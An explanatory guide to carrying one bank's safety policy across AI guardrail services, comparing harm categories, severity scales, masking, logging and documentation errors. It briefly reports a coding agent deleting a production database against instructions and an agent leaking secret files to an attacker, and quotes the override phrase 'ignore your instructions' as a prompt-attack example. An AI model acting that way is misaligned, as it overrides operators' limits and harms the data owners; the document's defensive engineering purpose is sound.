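# Translating one safety policy across different AI guardrail providers

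## What does it mean to carry one safety policy to several guardrail providers?

A guardrail is a check that runs outside the main model in software built on large language models. It inspects the prompt a user sends or the response the model writes, and allows the text, blocks it, changes it or logs it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offer guardrails as services, and other developers publish guard models that anyone can run. A company that runs all its applications on one cloud can pick one of these and configure it once. A company on two or three clouds usually wants the same safety policy on each, so it has to write the policy separately in each service's settings. The services sort harm into different categories, grade it on different scales and recognize different kinds of personal data, so parts of the policy can change in translation.

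"Policy" means different things in different fields. According to Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, security engineers use it for formal access rules, application developers for checks on output, and reinforcement-learning researchers for the behavior a model has learned. Baracaldo uses it to mean a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. By that definition, "mask account numbers" is a policy, but the EU's data protection regulation is not yet one, because people must first break it down into smaller rules. Here, a specification is the provider-independent statement of what a system should allow, block or change. A provider, or backend, is the service or model that carries out a check.

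### Where the check sits

According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems use separate guard models to filter the prompt before it reaches the main model and the response afterward. Each filter requires an extra pass through the guard model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for Amazon's service. Bedrock compares the prompt with every configured rule in parallel. If this check blocks the prompt, the application receives a preset message and Bedrock discards the main model's work. Otherwise, Bedrock checks the model's response, which reaches the application unchanged, with sensitive details masked, or replaced by a preset message.

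Guardrails can check agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases or email, at more points. Microsoft's Foundry platform supports four: the user's input, the request an agent is about to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview.

A guardrail may flag a text without blocking it. Model Armor, a Google service, can return a verdict that a text should be blocked, but Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* makes the calling service responsible for holding the text back. A guardrail also does not improve the model behind it. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters on Google's Gemini models as a barrier against harmful output, with no direct influence on how the model behaves.

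Operators could instead put the rules in the model's own instructions, which would move between clouds without translation. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because nothing guarantees that the model will comply, and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares written instructions with an external check in a small experiment. An agent instructed in writing not to leak data sent secret files to an attacker in all five trials. With a rule-based monitor outside the agent, it did so in none. Five trials with one small model cannot establish a rate, and a content classifier is much less exact than that monitor. Still, the experiment shows why operators want a check that does not depend on the main model following instructions.

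### The providers, and why a company may need more than one

Vendors revise these products often. The descriptions of cloud services here follow the vendors' documentation as it stood in early December 2026.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six safeguards: content filters, denied topics, word filters, sensitive information filters, checks of an answer against its source, and checks against logical rules. An application can call the service without using a model hosted on Bedrock.

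Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety provides classification models that detect harmful content. Foundry guardrails package these models as named collections of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points to scan for it, and the action to take.

Google has two separate guardrails. The Gemini filters are part of the API developers use to call Gemini models. Model Armor is a standalone screening service that Google Cloud also offers for applications hosted by other cloud companies.

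OpenAI's moderation API scans text for hate speech, harassment and other violations, in the description of *OneShield* (2025), a paper on a competing guardrail.

Open guard models are classifiers that an organization can run on its own machines. Meta's Llama Guard models use a fixed list of harms, which had six categories in the first version and 13 in the third, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). A newer type, the policy-conditioned guard model, takes the operator's written policy as input along with the text it classifies. One of them, *SingGuard* (2026), has a default list of harms that operators can narrow, expand or supplement with their own rules at run time. Such models are attractive because an organization could ideally change a guardrail's behavior by editing the policy, without retraining, according to *SafePyramid* (2026).

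Few companies set out to use several guardrail providers. NimblePros' *Beyond the Prompt, Part 5* (2026), a guide from a software consultancy, lists the common causes as an acquisition, compliance rules in several regions, or a deliberate plan for resilience. A bank that buys a smaller lender may inherit applications on another cloud. A bank that wants a backup for its main guardrail needs a second service ready to apply the same rules. Even one vendor can amount to two backends. AWS, for example, warns that features may vary by region and publishes a separate guide for its European Sovereign Cloud.

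A company could instead send all its text to a single provider, because both Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor accept text from applications that run elsewhere. That removes the translation problem, but it also moves every prompt into another company's cloud, which a regional data rule may forbid, and leaves no backup. NimblePros advises teams that work on only one cloud against vendor neutrality, saying it usually costs more than it saves.

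### A guardrail as a function

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define a provider's guardrail as a service that computes a risk score S(y) for a model's output y and compares it with a threshold τ. If S(y) ≤ τ, the output passes; otherwise the user gets nothing. A false negative is a forbidden text that the guardrail allows, and a false positive is a permitted text that it blocks. Kuamr and colleagues argue that reducing false negatives always reduces usefulness or usability.

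This definition is too small for most real policies. It covers only outputs, and its only verdicts are accept and reject, so it has no room for masking, which hides a detail and lets the rest through. A fuller version is

g(x, c) = a

where x is the text, c is the context and a is an action: allow, block, mask or log. Context includes whether the text is a prompt or a response, what the user asked, and which documents the answer is supposed to rest on. The request format in AWS's *apply_guardrail* has places for exactly these things: the caller marks the text as input or output and can label parts of it as the query, the source material or the content to check.

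The same text can require different actions in different contexts. Whether "The fee is 12 euros" is supported depends on the price list it is checked against. "Would that one suit me?" is harmless alone, but after a discussion of an investment fund it is a request for personal advice. Model Armor examines each prompt and response independently, with no conversation history, so it lacks the context needed for a policy that depends on earlier turns.

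Each provider p with settings s yields a function g(p, s). Carrying a policy from one provider to another means choosing settings for each so that the two functions return the same actions on the same inputs. The backends are behaviorally equivalent if they do this within a stated tolerance, such as disagreeing on at most one test text in a hundred. Equivalent backends can still make the same mistakes.

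### A bank with five rules

AWS illustrates its denied topics, which are subjects an operator forbids in plain words, with a bank that wants its assistant to stay away from investment advice. A slightly fuller version of that bank makes a good test case. Suppose it runs a customer assistant on several clouds, with this specification:

1. Block hateful or violent text of moderate seriousness and above.
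2. Give no personal investment advice, but explain the bank's own products.
3. Mask other people's names and account numbers in answers.
4. State only what the supplied documents support.
5. Refuse if a check cannot run.

Baracaldo sorts policies from strict to fuzzy by how they are defined, and enforcement mechanisms from hard to soft by how far they can guarantee a result. A ban on a fixed list of words is strict, and a program can enforce it identically every time, whereas a ban on hateful speech is fuzzy and usually enforced by a trained classifier, with no guarantee of success. The bank's first rule is fuzzy. The third is mixed. Account numbers follow patterns that software can match. Baracaldo counts names as a concrete target too, but no pattern fits all names, and a system can apply "other people's" only if it is given the customer's identity.

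The second rule contains an exception, so a policy format needs a place to record it. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written format with two lists for each risk, one of content a reply cannot contain and one of content it may contain. Personal recommendations would go in the first list and product explanations in the second. The aim is to specify a policy once and leave the means of enforcement open. A commercial guardrail with only a "forbidden" field has no place for the second list.

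The fifth rule is about the function g, not about any text. If a guardrail service times out, g returns no action, and no setting in that service can help, so the refusal has to come from the code that called it.

### Intent, settings and behavior

The policy the bank intends, the settings it gives each provider, and the behavior that results are separate things, and any two of them can differ. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes a similar division for trained AI systems. It separates the objective that designers have in mind ("wishes"), the one they build into a system ("blueprint"), and the one that best describes what the system does ("behaviour"), and it attributes different failures to the gaps between them.

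A safety policy can lose its intended meaning when it is translated into a provider's settings. Palumbo and colleagues, whose monitor needs rules written in a formal logic language, warn that a language model translating from English may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the source, or misrepresent a condition. Enforcing the rules cannot fix these errors, because the rules don't contain the missing intent. They therefore check coverage (whether every requirement has at least one formal rule) and faithfulness (whether the source text justifies every rule). A person filling in a provider's settings page can make the same two checks.

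Such errors have been measured in access control, a neighboring field. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) turned written access policies into a machine-readable form and loaded them into the Policy Machine, an enforcement program from the US standards institute NIST. The program accepted every statement, but before a stricter export, 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) gave more access than the written policy states. Access rules are more precise than rules about hateful text, so this percentage doesn't apply to guardrails. But for guardrails too, a system's acceptance of the settings is weak evidence that they carry the intended meaning.

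A setting can also stay the same while its effect changes. AWS periodically updates the models behind Bedrock's safeguards, and because the updates apply automatically, a bank that has changed nothing for months may find that different texts get through. On Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully overrides the guardrail on the underlying model. The bank's violence setting on the model then has no effect on that agent, although it still appears in the configuration.

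The remaining gap, between intent and behavior, can appear even when each step looks sound. Suppose the bank translates "moderate seriousness" as the medium level of Microsoft's violence filter, which sounds equivalent. Microsoft places references to known mass shootings at that level, even when the text does not endorse or glorify them. The filter could therefore block a message from a widow who writes that her husband died in such a shooting and asks how to close his account. That would be the documented behavior, but not what the bank intended. Reviewing the settings would not reveal the problem, but testing a message like hers would.

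### Four ways a rule can change

A rule can be *dropped*, so that nothing enforces it. Foundry's check for unsupported claims, which is in preview, works for models but not for agents. If the bank adds that check to a guardrail and assigns the guardrail to an agent, rule four appears in the settings but does not take effect.

A *narrowed* rule catches less than the bank intended, which produces false negatives. Model Armor's basic mode for sensitive data covers six types, including credit card and financial account numbers. Personal names are not among them, so half of rule three is not enforced. The rule's action also changes, because basic mode can detect sensitive data but not mask it. The advanced mode allows finer detection and masking, so this loss comes from the configuration the bank chose, not from a limit of Model Armor itself.

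Rule two carries the opposite risk on Bedrock, where it can be widened until it covers permitted text. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* tells operators not to write exceptions into a topic's definition, so "but explain the bank's own products" has to be left out. AWS's sample definition of investment advice includes inquiries about the management or allocation of funds to generate returns, which could well cover a customer's question about how the bank's own savings plan pays interest.

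Finally, a rule can keep its wording while the filter applies it to a *different quantity*. Rule one concerns severity, meaning how serious the harmful content is, and Microsoft's levels measure severity. Bedrock's content filters act on confidence, which AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains is how likely the classifier thinks it is that a text belongs to a harm category. Gemini's filters also use probability. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might find the second more severe. If the bank copies "medium" from Foundry to Bedrock, the filter may block an obvious but mild insult and let through a serious threat made in indirect language. Reviewers can easily miss the change because both settings pages use the same word.

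## Which kinds of rule can each provider express?

A provider can enforce only the rules it has settings for. Every provider has some setting for the bank's first rule, on hateful or violent text. The calling code has to handle the fifth rule, on failed checks. Support for the rules on investment advice, masking and unsupported claims varies by provider.

The table follows documentation from early December 2026, except that Amazon's list of safeguards dates from July. Microsoft's two products share a column because Microsoft now groups them as Foundry Safety. The information on Microsoft's word lists, and on whether its prompt-attack check covers prompts, responses or both, comes from Bifrost's *Azure Content Safety*, a manual page from May 2026. Prompt attacks are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions or its safety training. Bifrost is a gateway, a service that sits between applications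 and models and calls guardrails for them. In the table, "Both" means prompts and responses. A dash means the feature isn't in the documentation, though the product may still have it.

| | Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety and Foundry | Gemini filters | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct; both | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm; both | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content; responses | Gemini's four, plus child sexual abuse material; both |
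| Prompt attacks | Prompts | Prompts | — | Both |
| Denied topics | Both | — | — | Custom topics; both |
| Word lists | Exact match; both | Custom blocklists | — | — |
| PII | Block or mask; both | Detect or block; both | Fixed filter; responses | Detect, or mask in advanced mode; both |
| Grounding | Responses | Responses; preview, models only | — | — |
| Images | Harm categories; both | Harm categories | — | — |
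| Main source | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud | Google Cloud |

Personally identifiable information (PII) includes details such as names and account numbers. A grounding check tests whether the supplied source text supports the answer.

A bank that used only the Gemini filters could express its first rule and a rigid version of its third. Adding Model Armor would give it custom topics and masking, but no grounding check. Google's separate Check Grounding service does that. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested it alongside Amazon's and Microsoft's checks. So a bank might need three Google services to cover what it configures in one Bedrock guardrail.

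Each vendor also offers checks that the bank's five rules don't cover. Model Armor looks for malicious links. Microsoft can scan responses for copyrighted text, and a Foundry control called Task Adherence looks for agents' tool calls that don't match the user's request. A team that depends on one of these checks may find no equivalent on another cloud.

Some policies need different rules for prompts and responses, and not every provider can express that. A bank, for example, may accept insults from an angry customer but never want its assistant to insult anyone. Bedrock can express this because AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* gives each category one strength for prompts and another for responses. For Model Armor, Google Cloud recommends separate templates for prompts and responses. The Gemini filters don't have separate settings. Google Cloud describes their four configurable categories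 as checks on responses, and the only specific reason it gives for rejecting a prompt is prohibited content, which usually means child sexual abuse material. A hateful prompt would therefore reach the model, and the configurable filters would check only the reply.

Google's documentation lists "off" as the default for every configurable Gemini filter category from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, but a sample request further down the same page marks "block medium and above" as the default. An adapter, the code that turns a specification into one provider's settings, should therefore set all four categories explicitly.

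### Where bullying and self-harm belong

Vendors use similar category names but divide harm among them differently. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* limits hate to attacks based on identity, such as race or religion. It classifies other demeaning or mocking language as insults, a category that AWS says people also label bullying. Google similarly separates hate speech, which targets identity or protected attributes, from harassment, which covers threatening, bullying or abusive comments aimed at another individual.

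Microsoft puts harassment and bullying under hate and fairness. It also lists "bullying and intimidation" under violence and self-harm, so bullying appears in three of its four harm categories.

The providers' definitions of violence differ more. Amazon's covers glorifying or threatening physical harm. Microsoft's also covers weapons and any language about physical actions intended to injure or kill. Google has no violence category, so threats fall under harassment, and text that promotes or enables a harmful activity falls under dangerous content. Microsoft's violence filter could block the widow's message about a mass shooting, which neither Amazon's definition nor any of Google's covers.

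The next table applies the published definitions to seven kinds of text. One column covers both of Google's guardrails because they define their four shared categories identically.

| Text | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a group for its religion | Hate | Hate and fairness | Hate speech |
| Insult to one person, with no mention of identity | Insults | Hate and fairness | Harassment |
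| Threat to hurt someone | Violence | Violence | Harassment |
| Factual mention of a mass shooting | None | Violence | None |
| Plea for help with thoughts of self-harm | None | Self-harm | None |
| Instructions for self-harm | Possibly misconduct | Self-harm | Dangerous content |
| Request for a way to defraud a relative | Misconduct | None | Possibly dangerous content |

Microsoft gives the bullying message "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate. Because the message mentions no identity, it belongs under insults on Amazon and under harassment on Google. If the bank turns on only the hate category at each provider, at the strictest setting, Microsoft's filter should catch the message, but it falls outside the other two providers' hate categories. To match Microsoft's single category, the bank must set both hate and insults on Amazon, and both hate speech and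 harassment on Google.

On Amazon or Google, the bank can block hate speech and allow ordinary insults. If it moves its policy to Microsoft, it can no longer separate the two cleanly, because one threshold governs both and the medium level of hate covers insults to individuals as well as contempt for groups.

Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has lost a friend to suicide, is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. Amazon has no category for this message, because the writer is not glorifying violence, threatening anyone or seeking information about a crime. The message doesn't fit Google's categories either, because harassment requires a target other than the writer and a plea for help does not promote anything dangerous.

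Microsoft's self-harm category corresponds to several categories at Amazon and Google, neither of which has one for the plea for help. Microsoft classifies a taunt telling someone to kill himself as self-harm of medium severity, but the same taunt fits Amazon's insults category and Google's harassment category. Instructions for self-harm fit Google's dangerous content category and perhaps Amazon's misconduct category, which includes seeking or providing information about harming a person.

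The gap matters even to a bank that would never block such a plea. A sensible specification might call for passing the customer to a trained employee, which requires a signal to the application that the subject has come up. Microsoft's classifier provides that signal. On Bedrock or Model Armor, the bank could try to define self-harm as a custom topic, within the limits those services place on topic definitions.

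Amazon's misconduct category explicitly includes fraud, which a bank is likely to care about more than most companies, but Microsoft's four harm categories don't include it. If the bank moved from Bedrock to Foundry and carried over only the filters with matching names, it would lose that protection, and no setting would show an error.

OpenAI's moderation API appears to separate hate speech from harassment, as Google does, but the OneShield paper's description is too brief to build a mapping on. A team should work from OpenAI's current category list.

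A category's definition only roughly predicts what the classifier will flag. A Google Cloud code sample instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the sample output, the filter blocks the answer as harassment, with a probability score of 0.72. The universe is not "another individual", so the harassment definition should have excluded this text. On Bedrock, a single text can also trigger several categories, each with its own confidence level. A team can use the mapping table to choose which filters to configure, but only tests on real messages will show whether the providers' filters catch the same texts.

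### What operators cannot switch off

Some filters apply regardless of the operator's specification. Model Armor always screens for child sexual abuse material. Gemini's fixed filters also screen for it, and they block responses that contain sensitive personal information.

Few operators would object to the first of these, but the filter for personal data can conflict with the bank's third rule, which requires masking. Suppose an answer explains how to close an account and includes another person's details. The bank wants those details hidden and the explanation delivered. If the fixed filter flags the answer, Gemini discards all of it, and the bank cannot make the filter less strict. Google Cloud's page does not list which details count as sensitive, so the bank would have to test whether a customer can see his own account number.

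Microsoft's classifiers grade text as safe, low, medium or high, and no setting can block text graded safe. Technical specifications of guns count as safe in a neutral context, as does talk of hunting. So a toy shop that wanted its assistant to avoid guns altogether would need a word list, because the violence filter could not do this at any threshold.

On Bedrock, refusals can come from outside the customer's guardrail. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* describes three other layers: each model's safety training, its developer's use policies, and Amazon's own abuse detection. Its examples of legitimate users affected include police analysts reviewing threats and healthcare providers processing notes from crisis interventions. A bank's fraud team that asks a model to summarize scam emails could get a refusal even with every Bedrock filter set to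 "none".

If the bank puts the same guardrail in front of two models, one may decline a request that the other answers. This makes the two backends harder to compare, because anyone reading a log that records only "no answer" will attribute the model's refusal to the guardrail. AWS advises customers to confirm that the model's provider permits their use case, then measure refusals on their own data.

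Operators also have limited control over when a filter changes. Google keeps the Gemini filters fixed for a released model but may change them for the next one, so a bank that upgrades its model may also get a different filter. Amazon's updates are automatic, so the two services' filters can change at different times and become less alike.

### What happens after a detection

According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock can block text, mask it or only report what it detects. Masking replaces a sensitive detail with a tag such as {NAME}. Only the sensitive information filters offer masking, so Bedrock cannot mask an insult and let the rest of the sentence through.

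The reporting option, which AWS calls detect mode, lets a team test a setting on live traffic. In AWS's example, a violence filter at high strength detects a text with low confidence, takes no action and records the detection in the trace, a report that Bedrock returns with its response. The team can then see that the filter would have blocked the text, and lower the filter's strength if blocking it would have been a mistake. If the team disables the check instead, Bedrock does not evaluate the text, so the trace contains no detection.

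Foundry's controls can annotate or block, in Microsoft's description. An annotation labels the text and leaves it in place, much like Amazon's detect mode.

The Gemini filters have two settings that block nothing. "Off" returns no scores, while "block none" returns them so that the application can apply its own rules. Only "block none" is a detect mode, so a team that translated Amazon's detect mode as "off" would lose the scores it wanted to collect. Google does not make "block none" available to all users.

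Model Armor's equivalent is called "inspect only". Model Armor records the detection in Cloud Logging, Google's log service, and integrated services continue as normal. Google Cloud warns that the mode provides no useful information if the operator has not enabled Cloud Logging.

Logs can break a privacy rule. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that text blocked by a guardrail appears in readable form in Bedrock's invocation logs if the customer has turned them on. If Bedrock withheld an answer because it contained account numbers, those numbers would then be stored in the bank's records. Model Armor discards the text it analyzes unless the operator enables logging, and the log may then contain fragments of that text. The bank's third rule concerns answers to customers, but the bank probably did not mean to leave the same details in a log.

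Blocking also takes different amounts of work. With Model Armor, the calling service has to hold the text back, so an application that the bank runs on another cloud has to do the following:

1. Send the customer's prompt to Model Armor.
2. Read the verdict, and stop if it is to block.
3. Otherwise send the prompt to the model.
4. Send the model's answer to Model Armor and read the second verdict.
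5. Deliver the answer, or a message of the bank's own.

If a programmer forgets the second step, Model Armor will detect violations, but they will all still reach the model. Google's integrated services perform these steps themselves when the operator selects "inspect and block". Code written for one of those integrations may therefore lack steps that the same bank needs elsewhere.

When Gemini's filter blocks an answer, it stops the model from generating more text, clears the content of the response, and returns a code for the reason. "SAFETY" means one of the four configurable categories, "SPII" means sensitive personal information, and "RECITATION" means the answer may have been repeating source material. For a rejected prompt, the code is in a separate field called the block reason. The customer sees nothing unless the application supplies a message, whereas Bedrock sends one the operator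 wrote in advance.

An adapter has to distinguish between these codes, because counting every incomplete answer as a guardrail block would make Gemini look stricter than it is. "MAX_TOKENS" means that the answer hit its length limit, which has nothing to do with safety. "OTHER" covers all remaining causes, and Google Cloud mentions unsupported languages in its note on that code.

### Single messages and whole sessions

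Most of these checks evaluate the text they receive without using the conversation to interpret it. Chat applications often send the earlier turns with each new prompt, and AWS lets developers tag the part that Bedrock should evaluate so that the filters skip the history. This keeps an old insult from triggering the filter again at every turn, but it also removes context that might explain the latest message.

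On November 29, 2026, Amazon announced an alternative called stateful guardrails, which take the session into account, according to AiSeek's summary of the announcement, *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). The application sends its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the earlier turns. Bedrock then selects the parts relevant to the current turn and uses them to judge it.

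The preview contains two checks. The first looks for prompt attacks and is meant to reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. For example, a developer may tell a coding agent to ignore generated files, an ordinary instruction that resembles the attack phrase "ignore your instructions." The check uses the session as context, so it should be able to tell the two apart and to catch an attack spread over several turns or hidden in the result of a tool call. The second examines prompts and tool calls for security threats, such as connections to known malicious addresses or commands that could expose passwords.

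AiSeek notes that Amazon gave no error rates for either check, so it is unknown how much the session helps. The preview is open only to approved customers and only in two US regions, so a European bank with a data-residency rule may be unable to use it even if Amazon approves the bank.

Both checks run through InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface Amazon introduced in June. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that developers can call individual checks at any step of an agent's work without first creating a guardrail. The interface returns numeric scores for severity and confidence, and the application sets its own thresholds. It never blocks or masks anything, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. In this respect it resembles Model Armor more than the older Bedrock interface. A bank that moved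 to it would have to write the enforcement itself. Before a risky tool call, for example, the application could stop the agent, ask the user to confirm, or log the call and continue.

The new interface also covers fewer kinds of rule. The request format in AWS's *Using the API* has fields for harm categories, prompt attacks and sensitive information, but none for denied topics or grounding. The stateful checks would not help with the question "Would that one suit me?" after a discussion of an investment fund, because it is neither an attack nor a security threat. The bank's rule on investment advice still has no check that is documented to follow the conversation.

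### Errors in third-party feature tables

Teams comparing providers often start from someone else's table, such as the one in Bifrost's manual. In the May 2026 version, the table lists "No" for hallucination detection for both Bedrock and Azure, and "No" for image support for Azure.

Amazon's documentation contradicts the first of these. AWS says contextual grounding checks detect and filter hallucinations, meaning answers that the source does not support or that do not address the question. The November 2026 version of Bifrost's page on Bedrock also lists contextual grounding among the capabilities. For Azure, Microsoft publishes severity definitions for images in all four harm categories, and Foundry has its preview check for unsupported claims. Maxim AI, the company behind Bifrost, itself advertises groundedness detection as part of the Azure integration.

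The table may describe what Bifrost can pass along instead of what each provider can do. Maxim AI says Bedrock is the only first-class integration in Bifrost that supports images today, which suggests that the "No" for Azure describes the gateway. The Azure settings that Bifrost lists fit this reading, since they cover harm categories, prompt attacks, copyrighted text and word lists but not images or grounding. For Bedrock, the explanation works only if Bifrost added grounding between May and November. Either way, a reader who relies on the table could rule out a provider for lacking a feature it has, or buy a second service for a feature that only the gateway lacks.

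Denied topics on Bedrock are described in plain language, and Bifrost's table lists "custom policies" for Bedrock. Yet another row of the table marks Bedrock as having no custom rules in natural language. Bifrost may intend a narrower meaning, but the table does not define its rows.

Vendors' pages also contain mistakes. AWS's reference page for content filters describes four harmful categories but lists six accepted values, adding misconduct and prompt attacks. An adapter written from the description alone would leave out misconduct, which covers fraud. The list of accepted values is a safer guide to what a team can configure, and a test message for each category will show whether the filter responds. A team that uses a gateway should send each test message both directly to the provider and through the gateway.

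## Do "low", "medium" and "high" mean the same thing?

Once the bank has found the right categories on each service, it has to decide how strict each filter should be. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer settings named low, medium and high, but the words don't mean the same thing across services. "High" is the strictest setting on Bedrock and the most lenient active setting on Foundry. The services also differ in whether their filters act on confidence, severity or both.

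The Bedrock row below follows documentation from August 2026, the Foundry row from June and the Gemini row from July.

| Service | Quantity | Most lenient active setting | Middle setting | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Confidence | Low | Medium | High |
| Foundry | Severity | High | Medium | Low |
| Model Armor | Confidence | High | Medium and above | Low and above |
| Gemini filters | Probability, alone or with severity | Block only high | Block medium and above | Block low and above |

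### How each scale works

Bedrock's classifier gives each text a confidence of none, low, medium or high in every harm category. The operator separately chooses a filter strength, and a higher strength lowers the confidence required to block a text. At low strength, the filter blocks only texts rated harmful with high confidence. Medium strength also blocks those with medium confidence, and high strength adds those with low confidence.

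AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists separate fields for confidence and filter strength in Bedrock's results. If a strict filter blocks a text on weak evidence, the strength is high and the confidence is low. An adapter that copied the strength into a shared log as the confidence would record a low-confidence detection as a high-confidence one.

Microsoft's *Harm categories* bases severity on the consequences of showing the content. The text classifier uses a scale from 0 to 7 and can reduce it to 0, 2, 4 and 6 by lowering each odd score by one. Bifrost matches Microsoft's low, medium and high thresholds to 2, 4 and 6. Each threshold catches its own level and everything above it.

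Trimming the scale loses some distinctions. Microsoft's example of level 2 hate is "I hate you," while its level 3 example describes a whole identity group as aggressive. Both become 2 on the trimmed scale, so no cutoff can separate them. An application that calls Azure AI Content Safety directly can block from level 3 upward if it requests all eight levels. The default is four, according to Microsoft's *Text Operations*. Foundry's guardrails offer only the three named thresholds.

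Model Armor also measures confidence, as Bedrock does, but names its settings after the lowest confidence that triggers the filter. It flags only near-certain violations at "high", and anything with even a slight indication of a violation at "low and above". Bedrock's high strength therefore corresponds to Model Armor's "low and above", although the two classifiers may assign different confidence to the same sentence.

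OpenAI's moderation API returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category, and developers can apply their own cutoff to it. An answer on a Microsoft support forum, *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, warns that these scores don't map directly to Azure's levels and that any conversion would be rough. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* explains how cutoffs work on IBM's filter for hate, abuse and profanity, which also scores text from 0 to 1. A cutoff of 0.1 or 0.2 catches more harmful text but can also flag safe text. At 0.8 or 0.9, the filter may miss harmful text, but what it flags is more likely to be harmful.

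### Copying "high" from Amazon to Microsoft

Suppose the bank sets Bedrock's hate and violence filters to high because it wants them strict, and an engineer then copies "high" into Foundry's settings. Foundry will flag only the most severe content. Microsoft's examples of medium-severity hate and violence should both get through. The first is a statement that old people should not be hired and belong in nursing homes, and the second is an instruction to kill a stranger in another city, with an explanation of why nobody will catch the killer. On Bedrock, the high setting would block both texts if the classifier had even low confidence that they were harmful.

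Copying "low" from Bedrock to Foundry causes the opposite error. A bank that chose Bedrock's most lenient filter would get Foundry's strictest, which should block "Some people just need to be slapped", Microsoft's example of level 3 violence.

"Medium" is the middle setting on both services, so a team that tests its adapter only at medium will not notice the reversal. The adapter needs a table that maps Bedrock's high to Foundry's low and Bedrock's low to Foundry's high. This puts the settings in the right order of strictness, but they still aren't equivalent, because Bedrock's are based on confidence and Foundry's on severity.

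### Contradictory labels in Microsoft's documentation

Microsoft's documentation may mislead an engineer about which threshold is stricter. In its guide to severity levels, Microsoft labels the low threshold, which flags content of low severity and higher, the "least restrictive setting". It labels the high threshold, which flags only the most severe content, "most restrictive". A filter that flags more text restricts more, so these labels are the wrong way round. Microsoft repeats them in its overview of guardrails, and both pages still had them in June 2026.

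Some of Microsoft's advice has the same problem. Its setup guide tells operators to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and adjusting downward later. With the documented thresholds, operators who do this will start with the most lenient filter and make it stricter. The overview's troubleshooting section also gives "High blocking" as a reason a guardrail might block legitimate content.

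Other Microsoft pages are consistent with the thresholds' documented behavior. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the older version of the Foundry portal, calls filtering at low, medium and high severity the strictest configuration. A separate Microsoft moderation feature for Windows lets through levels 0 to 3 at the medium setting and only 0 and 1 at low. A programming reference from Microsoft (2024) is harder to interpret because the field name, "allowedContentLevel", suggests that content at the chosen level gets through, but the description calls it the level at which content is filtered.

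The portal may explain part of the confusion. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, a customer's post on Microsoft's support forum, reports that the portal and the documentation gave opposite meanings for "high". Azure support recommended "high" to let more severe content through, but when Kumar tried it, the filter blocked more. An unofficial guide for insurers, *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails* (2026), lists the portal's options as "High blocking", "Medium blocking" and "Lowest blocking", with high blocking covering all three severity levels. If the portal's labels refer to the amount of blocking and the documentation's thresholds refer to severity, then "most restrictive" would be a correct description of "high" in the portal. One forum post and one unofficial guide are weak evidence, and the portal may have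 changed since.

The bank can settle the question by sending the low-severity insult "I hate you! You are so stupid." to a test deployment twice, first with the threshold at low and then at high. Foundry's annotations show the severity it assigned and whether it filtered the text. If the assigned severity is low and the documentation is correct, Foundry will filter the message at the low setting and allow it at the high one. The bank should repeat the test for guardrails created in the portal and for those created through the API, since the same word may have different effects in each.

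### Gemini's two methods

Gemini's filters give each response a probability score and a severity score in every category. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and has a label of negligible, low, medium or high. The API's PROBABILITY method uses only the probability score. Its SEVERITY method uses both scores, and Google Cloud describes the thresholds as blocking when either score reaches the chosen level. By that description, SEVERITY blocks everything that PROBABILITY blocks at the same threshold, and possibly more.

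Google's sample output shows how the choice of method can change the result. In the sample, Gemini has blocked a response for dangerous content and also returns scores for the other categories. Hate speech has a probability of 0.11, which Google labels negligible, and a severity of 0.28, which it labels low. With hate speech set to BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE, the SEVERITY method would block the response for hate speech, but the PROBABILITY method would not. The sample does not mark hate speech as a reason for the block, but Google does not state the threshold, so the output does not show which method was used.

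Google's pages disagree about which method is the default. The July 2026 version of its guide gives SEVERITY. The January 2026 version of *SafetySetting*, an API reference page, gave probability. In June, Google Cloud still noted in the guide that models older than Gemini 1.5 default to PROBABILITY, so the reference may describe those older models. *Understand and configure safety settings*, from October 2026, defines the thresholds by "probability (or severity)" and does not name a default. An adapter can avoid the problem by always setting the method.

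The method can also depend on where the operator sets the threshold, because the Google Cloud console uses only probability. If the bank tests "block most" in the console and then sets BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE through the API with the SEVERITY method, it may get a stricter filter. Google has two versions of the Gemini API, and only the one on its Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) returns severity scores.

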